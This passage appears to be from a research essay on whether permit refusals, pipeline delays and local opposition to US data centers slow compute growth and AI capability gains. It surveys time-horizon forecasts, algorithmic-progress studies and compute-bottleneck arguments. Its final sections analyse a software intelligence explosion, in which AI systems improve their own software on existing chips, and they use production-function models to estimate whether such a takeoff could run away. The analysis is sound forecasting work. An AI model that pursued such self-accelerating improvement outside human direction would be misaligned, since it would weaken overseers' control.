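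The Financial Times published a larger count in October, from the regulatory intelligence firm RegLayer. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) reports that 47 large projects had "fallen through" in 2026. A Korean account of the same count, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), reports that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed or withdrawn, or had failed to win approval. Many of the 47 may therefore still open. The newspaper attributes the trouble to a combination of power, permits and money.

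None of these dollar figures converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, estimates that 857 megawatts of computing equipment at one large campus will cost $32.5 billion (Epoch AI (2026)). At that price, Relae's $64 billion would pay for about 1.7 gigawatts. But chips and servers make up about 80% of a data center's cost, according to a Bank of America figure that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and developers often announce only the price of the buildings. If Relae's total covers only buildings, it would correspond to more than 8 gigawatts.

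Counts in megawatts avoid the problem. Local opposition ended 25 projects totaling 4.7 gigawatts in 2025, according to Heatmap data reported in Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025*. An analyst at the financial firm Baird counted two such cancellations in 2023, according to Construction Dive. Heatmap's projects averaged about 190 megawatts. If Relae's 16 were of similar size, opponents stopped about 3 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, or 12 gigawatts a year at that pace.

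Many of those projects would not have opened anyway. Analysts at Bernstein, an equity research firm, think only about 35% of planned facilities are feasible, according to Christian. Applying that share leaves roughly 4 gigawatts a year. SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply that the United States will add about 45 gigawatts a year in 2027 and 2028, which is when projects refused today would mostly have opened. So cancellations at the current pace might remove a tenth of new American capacity in those years, or less if some developers build elsewhere. This estimate is crude because refused projects may be more or less feasible than average, and it leaves out delays to projects that survive.

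### Project Jupiter

The delay to one site, Oracle's campus in southern New Mexico, may matter more than a whole quarter of cancellations. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstruct the case from public filings and count the campus among the few large, well-financed projects that permitting has clearly delayed.

The campus was to generate its own power from gas. Its developer applied for two separate plants with limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the 250 tons at which a plant counts as a major source of pollution. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and moved their decision from April to July. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in late April and applied to install fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons.

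That dealt with the air permit but not the fuel supply, because fuel cells also run on gas and the pipeline to deliver it had not been built. New Mexico's land office had refused the pipeline a route across state trust land in March. In April, staff at FERC, the federal energy regulator, protested that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The protest was not resolved by the deadline, and in May FERC began a full review, which included looking for routes that avoided state land. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029. Oracle has said that it is keeping to its original schedule, according to 정.

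The pipeline was to carry enough gas to generate two gigawatts or more, so a two-year delay would hold back a great deal of compute. The law was not the only obstacle. Buyers were waiting years for turbines, and the developer wrote in its filing that its choice of turbines would depend on which models it could buy. Knuhtsen and colleagues still treat the gas supply as the binding constraint, and the obstacles to that supply were legal.

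SemiAnalysis argues that opposition rarely stops projects that are well under way. The projects it kills usually have no equipment on order and no grid agreement, and local moratoriums mostly cover places with nothing under way. When Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban in April 2026, developers were planning less than 5 megawatts in the state. But SemiAnalysis published this in June, before the New York and Texas orders and the November votes. It also mainly covers capacity due in 2026, and most of those buildings already had their permits.

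### Credit, labor and power

In autumn 2026 money became scarce as well, which made the causes harder to separate. Shares in CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing capacity, fell 23.6% in one week in October, and some bonds in its industry traded at distressed prices, 정 reports. SB Energy, a developer backed by the investment company SoftBank, postponed or suspended its stock market listing. According to *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026), only a fraction of its 8.8-gigawatt pipeline was under construction and none of its data centers was operating. If projects like these fail, they will be counted in the same totals as projects that a county refused.

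A permit delay can also cause a financial failure. Interest accumulates while a site waits, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that lenders may renegotiate or withdraw. Bryant describes a $44.6 billion contract between the developer Nscale and the AI company Anthropic, which may be able to leave without penalty if Nscale misses its delivery dates. A slow permit could make Nscale miss those dates and lose the customer, and an analyst would then record the failure as a financing problem.

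The strongest buyers seemed safe from the financing squeeze over the summer. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute, but that was before the October falls.

The main obstacle that data center companies report depends on their role. In the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Foley 2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026), developers most often chose permitting as their top obstacle (53%), while providers chose supply chains (65%) and operators chose construction costs (50%). The difference between developers and providers makes sense, because developers deal with the county and providers have to find the equipment. All three groups expected energy to be the greatest obstacle through 2030.

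### What has opened anyway

Satellite images of finished sites give a better check on the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Worldwide, AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses. By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

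Commercial data center landlords have seen a similar boom. Capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, while vacancy fell to 1.4%, according to *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), a report on the property firm's figures. Customers were taking space as quickly as builders could finish it.

Growth this fast makes it implausible that legal friction has stopped the buildout, but it doesn't show how much faster capacity would have grown without the friction. The record is also a poor measure of the friction's effect because it depends only on the single largest site. If ten companies are building giant campuses and counties stop three, one of the other seven can set the record on nearly the same date. Total capacity would be lower than without the friction, but the trend in the record would hardly change.

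Timing is the other weakness. Epoch AI finds that campuses have typically taken two to two and a half years to go from land clearing to a gigawatt. The sites setting records in 2026 got their land and permits in 2024 or 2025, before the backlash was strong. If refusals in 2026 remove much capacity, the shortfall will mostly appear in 2028 and 2029.

### Where refused projects go

Companies have strong reasons to find a way around a refusal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt American data center and found that each year of delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the roughly $10 billion the site is worth over its life. A three-month delay costs about $178 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million and losing the usual state tax breaks would cost $338 million, both less than a year's delay. Most of the cost of delay comes from revenue, since such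 a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the ranking of these costs more than any single number, because the model rests on public data and contestable assumptions.

These costs fall on the owner and do not translate into compute lost to the world, but they explain why an owner would pay heavily to move. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that a project that met opposition in Memphis moved across the state line to Mississippi, citing a news story about a $20 billion data center that xAI is building there. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, uses the case to argue that local limits cannot work alone, because the turbines affect the same people's air from either side of the line. The case suggests a small loss of compute, since the world would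 have about as many chips running if the Mississippi site opens around the time the Memphis one would have.

Developers also refile with a changed design, or look for old industrial land and unincorporated areas that require fewer approvals. PowerPlay AI, an energy infrastructure company, is planning a 400-megawatt data center with its own gas supply near Abilene, Texas, in an area with no zoning restrictions (w.media, *PowerPlay AI plans 400 MW West Texas AI data center*, 2026). According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, this kind of on-site generation lets a site start operating a year or more sooner. But it costs more than grid power, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. On-site generation also suits sites of a few hundred megawatts better than record-setting multi-gigawatt campuses.

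Moving a refused project next door is getting harder because neighboring communities now act before a developer arrives. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several examples. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a pause when developers approached nearby towns. Independence County, Arkansas, has banned new projects through 2031, though nobody had proposed one. Like Boise's pause, these bans delay no building yet, but they remove places that a refused developer might have tried next. Relocating is easy when one county in ten refuses, but it could become very hard if most of the counties near a power line with spare capacity refused at once.

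A company can also build abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major operator needs about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth of the ten countries they rank by returns, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Their timelines exclude zoning and land planning, so they leave out much of the legal friction in the United States and elsewhere.

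Building in the Gulf or Europe has drawbacks too. The war with Iran has made the Gulf riskier, and data center owners there now also have to insure against Iranian drones. In Europe, public opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment, compared with about $77 billion in the United States, according to research by the consultancy STL Partners reported in The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). The American figure is far below the $130 billion that Data Center Watch counted in one quarter, which again suggests that these totals depend heavily on definitions.

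Critics of restrictions worry most about China. Morgan Stanley argued in August 2026 that China's government can put data centers where it wants with little local resistance, while American developers increasingly cannot (Fortune, 2026). But the United States started with a large lead. In 2025 it hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and China 14%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. These shares count chips by location, not ownership, and predate most of the backlash. Still, the United States would have had to lose about four-fifths of its compute to fall to China's level.

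If a data center in Virginia is refused a permit, its chips are also unlikely to end up in China, because American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced ones. China's own factories probably made only 1–4% as many AI chips as American companies did in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly produce. The speed of American permitting would not change how many chips that is. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Delay could still narrow the American lead by slowing the United States.

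### Chips or places to put them

Refusing data center sites reduces the world's computing capacity only if it leaves too few powered buildings for the available chips. Suppose factories make enough AI chips in a year to fill 20 gigawatts of data centers, and 25 gigawatts of powered buildings are ready to take them. If counties refuse 3 gigawatts of those buildings, 22 remain, which is enough for every chip. The refusals change where chips run and perhaps the cost of running them, but not how many run. If counties refuse 8 gigawatts, only 17 remain, and chips for 3 gigawatts sit in warehouses. Once refusals have used up the 5 spare gigawatts, each further gigawatt refused idles another gigawatt of chips.

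In 2026 the spare sites seem to be running out. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them," in a report quoted by Bryant. They expect American developers to lack about a third of the electricity needed for the chips sold through 2028. According to SynMax, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company was racing to secure power, land and buildings. Low vacancy in the main markets also suggests that sites are scarce.

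The surplus of chips may not last, though. SynMax predicts a surplus but concedes that it will appear only if factories produce chips faster than the grid can power them. Amazon typically buys servers just a few months before a data center opens, so construction delays also delay its orders, and chipmakers that see orders slipping will probably expand less. Over several years, a shortage of sites would then reduce the number of chips made instead of leaving chips idle, and the lost computing capacity would be harder to see.

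When power is in short supply, a zoning refusal mostly reassigns scarce equipment or transmission capacity to another buyer, with some delay while that buyer gets ready. If turbines are scarce and a county rejects a data center, the manufacturer sells that turbine to the next buyer. More generally, a cancelled equipment order frees a slot in a queue that is three or four years long (Knuhtsen et al.). Spare capacity on a transmission line can also be reassigned, provided another data center can use the same line.

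Legal friction removes more compute when it keeps a scarce input from being produced or from reaching any site. When a state rejects a gas plant, a pipeline or a transmission line, every data center that could have used it has less power available, and a county that welcomes developers can't replace that power. The New Mexico pipeline is one example, and orders like the Texas pause on new grid connections have a similar effect while they last. Counts of blocked data centers mostly record zoning votes, so they rarely include these decisions.

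## Does less new compute slow the growth of capability?

If blocked pipelines and refused permits leave AI companies with fewer chips in 2028 than they would have had, their models will improve more slowly only if chips were the limit. How much chips matter depends partly on whether people or AI systems do the research. In late 2026, people still seem to make most of the research choices that call for judgment. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). While people make most of these choices, extra compute raises capability in two ways, through larger training runs and more experiments.

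With the same methods, a model that has more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and trains on more data generally performs better. Experiments take longer to improve models, because the methods that work must first go into the next large training run, yet experiments use most of a company's research compute. A common assumption is that the final training run uses only about a tenth of that compute.

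Because of that split, a company that loses 10% of its chips can keep its next flagship model on schedule by cancelling experiments, and nobody outside would notice for a while. The harm would come later, because the company would find some methods late or not at all.

### Measuring capability in hours

Researchers usually measure the growth of capability by the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted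 chance of success is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they finish. It also doesn't mean that the system can do half of all two-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, unlike most work, and the human times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project.

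The 50% horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, at first doubling about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period but about 131 days for models released since 2023.

### A model that ties capability to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly, with one equation for each of the two routes.

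The first covers training. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute that goes into training, and A a multiplier for how far better methods stretch that compute:

Y = F(A × C)

F is whatever rule converts effective compute into a horizon. A company that doubles its training compute reaches the same horizon as one that finds methods twice as efficient.

The second equation covers experiments, with E for experiment compute:

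dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which methods improve. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra experiment compute helps, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As methods improve, A^β rises and lowers the growth rate, so experiment compute has to keep growing to keep that rate steady. Eventually the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

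Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total. The two equations combine into one:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of (E + C)

γ (gamma) is roughly the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for the training route and λ/β for the experiment route. The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and takes a λ/β of about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With those numbers, the horizon grows about 9% for every 10% growth in compute, and the two routes contribute almost equally.

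If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The evidence that they are constant is that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew steadily through 2025, forming nearly straight lines with nearly the same slope on a logarithmic chart. If γ had been shrinking, the horizon line would have bent.

But the steady growth of both compute and horizon is only weak evidence that one caused the other, since OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6 times a year. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let research depend on staff as well as compute, and give staff about two-thirds of the weight. In that model, if staff kept growing at the old rate while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45%, so the prediction hardly changes.

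They acknowledge a larger assumption. In the main model, research speed depends only on experiment compute, so a million extra researchers, human or artificial, would not increase it. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, and they offer the model only for the period before one begins. Whether AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute is a separate dispute.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

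The constant γ can be checked by comparing models that use the same methods but differ in size. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Meta trained Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so differences among them mostly come from compute.

The test has 30 data points, each giving a model's horizon on one benchmark. For most of them, Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizon from benchmark scores instead of running METR's tasks. They let each family start at its own level on each benchmark but fitted a single slope to all 30 points. The slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Meta had given its larger Llama models more parameters but no more training text, which wastes some compute. Adjusting for that raised the R² to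 0.949.

So more training compute lengthens horizons in a regular way, over about four orders of magnitude. Whitfill and colleagues do not call the result decisive, because it comes from two model families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. Comparing a small Llama with a large one also doesn't test whether experiment compute drives the discovery of better methods, which is the more contested half of the model.

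Measuring capability by how long tasks take humans may distort the slope. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. Models of the Llama 3.1 generation were probably at the short end of the scale, so a slope fitted to them may overstate how much extra compute helps with longer tasks.

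If each further step does need a larger increase in compute as tasks get longer, a slowdown in compute would delay progress more than the main model predicts. Whitfill and colleagues also modeled this case, where the slowdown delays the one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two in the main model.

### The projection and what happened in 2026

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which *The Information* had reported. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute would grow at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

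If the old trend continued, AI systems would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slower growth in compute, they would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. In this scenario, limited money slows the growth of compute, but the calculated delay would be the same if blocked construction slowed it by as much.

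Horizons in 2026 were well above the trend the projection starts from. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that the old pace implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the uncertainty range ran from 5.3 to 66. In November, METR added much longer tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

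A time horizon of one working month is about two doublings beyond one working week. Models would reach it around the middle of 2027 at the recent pace, or in early 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. For it to take until 2033, the pace would have to slow to about one doubling every three years.

Measurement errors are too small to close that gap. METR (2026) calculated in March that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation tried. Horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in four months at the recent pace and in about eight at the old one.

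This evidence counts against strict proportionality between compute growth and capability growth. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025, and cheaper chips would not make up the difference, so something other than total compute lengthened horizons in 2026. The evidence does not refute the claim that slower compute growth would slow capability, because the projected slowdown does not begin until about 2028.

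One possible explanation is reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check. It has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America, and most of METR's older tasks can be checked this way. Gains from a new training method can outpace compute for a while and then return to the slower trend. Another possible explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up research. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025, and thought that AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The two explanations have different implications for permits. If the burst came from a new training method, compute should matter as much as before once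 the burst fades. If AI systems are doing more of the research, the model is already going out of date.

### How much compute it takes to find a better method

A more direct objection to the experiment route is that many important methods came from small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the original research paper to estimate the total computation in its experiments and the size of the hardware.

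Some of the innovations took very little computation. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, did all their training on one machine with eight chips of a type already old when Llama 3 appeared. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

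Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a legal cap on compute. If nobody had been able to use more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, about half would still have been possible. A cap of eight H100s, which fit in a single server, would also have ruled out only about half. No plausible amount of legal friction would cut a large AI company to a tenth of the chips it has now, let alone to eight. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks some delay would probably do more good than harm, nonetheless concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

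He acknowledges that his figures are incomplete. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and companies often retest a method at much larger scale before using it in an expensive run. The catalogue also excludes innovations that the leading companies kept secret and everything that happens after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, so a cap might prevent fewer than half of the innovations.

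Finding new methods also takes more computation each year. Among innovations that used a significant amount of it, the amount needed grew about 2.5 times a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If that continued to 2028, the typical such innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand H100s could perform in roughly two months of realistic use. xAI's first Memphis cluster had more than 100,000 H100s, enough to run about a hundred such projects at once.

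A company of that size that lost a tenth of its chips could still run ninety experiments. It would have enough chips for any single experiment, but it would have to drop some, presumably the least promising ones first. So it would probably lose less than a tenth of its discoveries.

### Methods that need scale to pay off

Innovations differ greatly in usefulness, which a simple count ignores. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Everything they tested together reduced it by less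 than a factor of ten, and adding estimates from other papers brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. To reach a low level of performance, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. To reach a higher level, which takes a bigger training run, it needed 29 times less. An improvement like this is *scale-dependent*, meaning that it saves more when a developer has more compute.

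Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 2023 training budgets and estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of text gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and that rule also matters more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain the researchers could explain.

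The Transformer could easily have been developed under Barnett's caps, since its inventors used only a small fraction of the computing power of eight H100s. But getting most of its benefit takes more compute than the caps allow, and the catalogue measures only the compute used for discovery.

Discovering better algorithms may also require large experiments. A method whose benefit grows with compute can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small trial, and researchers who lack the compute for a large one will discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress."

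That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models tested had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest Llama 3.1, and the factor of 352 is sensitive to small errors in the slopes. The experiments did not cover improvements in training data or the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. The total is also about 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate.

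The length of the delay also matters, because the factor of 352 built up while training budgets grew enormously, and permits would hold compute back for a few years at most. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a one-year example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with three times as much in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If compute had stayed at the 2025 level, they would have been about 2.5 times as efficient, so the company would have kept most of the gain from better methods.

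Davidson, of the research group Forethought, asks whether AI systems could keep improving themselves on a fixed stock of chips, but the example also applies to human researchers whose new data centers are late. He wants AI companies to publish how much of each year's progress depends on larger runs, which nobody outside them knows. Until they do, a reasonable guess is that a shortage of a year or so would reduce this kind of gain only a little, and that one lasting five years would reduce it a great deal.

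### Slower scaling without any legal trouble

Compute growth may slow whatever counties and regulators do. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the delay between planning an AI project and putting the finished model into use, its lead time, grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in a company's compute. Each tenfold step needs something that takes longer to build:

| Investment in compute | Main requirement | Lead time |
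|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center and its power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Longer lead times slow growth because investors fund expansion in steps. Few will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once without knowing what it will earn, so they pay for one step, wait for the resulting products to make money, and then decide on the next. When each step takes longer, investors get that evidence later and provide the next round of money later. At OpenAI's 2025 pace of growth, a trillion-dollar stock of computing equipment would have come around 2030. Longer lead times delay it to about 2035.

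Epoch AI thinks that less new compute will limit a company's total compute before it limits the company's largest training runs. Companies can keep increasing training compute about fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips from other uses, and experiments would lose chips first.

The size of the effect is uncertain. xAI built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days, far faster than the usual one to two years, and governments or investors in enough of a hurry could speed up other projects too. Each tenfold increase in compute might then add closer to four months of lead time than a year. The record-setting sites of 2026 show little sign of the slowdown so far, but companies planned them before money became harder to raise that autumn.

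Slow permitting adds nothing to the lead time when a company can get its permits while it waits for money or a power plant. When the wait for a permit does hold up construction, it delays both the building and the evidence investors would get from it.

If a company expands its compute tenfold every two years, its compute grows about 3.2 times a year. If legal delays add six months to each tenfold expansion, growth falls to about 2.5 times a year, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model the time horizon grows a fifth more slowly for as long as the delays last. A single refusal delays one site once, and the company returns to its old growth path when a replacement opens. The growth rate falls only if the delay recurs with every expansion, as it might if approvals for gas pipelines or grid connections became slower nationwide.

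## Could takeoff run on existing chips and better software?

Whitfill and colleagues' time-horizon model leaves out the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which a company that could not get new data centers would run AI systems as researchers on its existing chips, let them improve its software, and then run more of them on the same chips. Denying the company a permit for another data center would do little to slow this kind of takeoff. This is the most serious objection to the idea that slow permitting delays takeoff.

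AI systems already do much of the work of AI research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, where the AI-written share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

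### How the loop works

An AI researcher is a copy of a model running on chips, so better software lets a company run more of them. Suppose a company has enough chips for 10,000 AI researchers, and they find a method that halves the computation each one needs. The company can now run 20,000 on the same chips. The next halving will probably be harder to find. Progress speeds up if that halving takes less than twice as much work as the last one, because the 20,000 finish sooner than the 10,000 did, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

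Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues give the condition in a simple form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

This is the equation for better methods in the time-horizon model, with research effort, R, in place of experiment compute. A is software efficiency, c is a constant, and λ and β have the same roles as before. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if

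r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles.

Chan and colleagues take estimates of r from earlier work on three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, though for two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1. Averaging the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today after about 17 months. If β exceeded λ by the same margin, each doubling would take about 31% longer than the last.

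These estimates probably overstate the strength of the loop, because they come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth. Chan and colleagues say r would be lower if compute were fixed. They also note that the estimates measure how efficiently companies can train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently companies can run one.

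The simple model also treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI must both use less compute for the tasks it can already do and learn to do more kinds of task. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only the range of tasks widens, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

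The software feedback loop needs a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the widening range of tasks, well above that threshold. His estimate for efficiency is barely above it, at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. But he counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for the possibility that experiments are the obstacle.

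### Why experiments may set a ceiling

People who doubt the loop reply that experiments take chips however many researchers there are. Economists describe this situation with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [w × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labor (human or AI), and w is the weight on compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much of the other is added.

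Take equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. The formula becomes

R = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With K and L both at 1, research effort is also 1. Doubling the labor raises it to 1.33, and ten times the labor raises it to 1.82. As labor grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and effort approaches 2, so a company with unlimited AI researchers and no new chips would do research only twice as fast as before.

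The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, as calculations in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) show:

| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited labor can multiply research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | about 100 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | no limit |

Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. If the same number applied to AI research, a software explosion could never make research more than about six times faster.

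The ceiling also depends on the equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would be 4 if compute had a weight of a quarter and 1.33 if compute had a weight of three-quarters. So the answer depends partly on which input is scarcer now.

If research effort hits a ceiling, the acceleration also ends, because new ideas keep getting harder to find and software improves more and more slowly. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the acceleration could continue only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. They think this is implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion on their own.

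### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Compute and labor are good substitutes if companies respond to that by buying far more compute per employee, and complements if they keep nearly the same mix.

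Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between research compute and cognitive labor when they counted raw compute. An elasticity that high would mean labor can easily substitute for compute, so an intelligence explosion would be possible without more chips.

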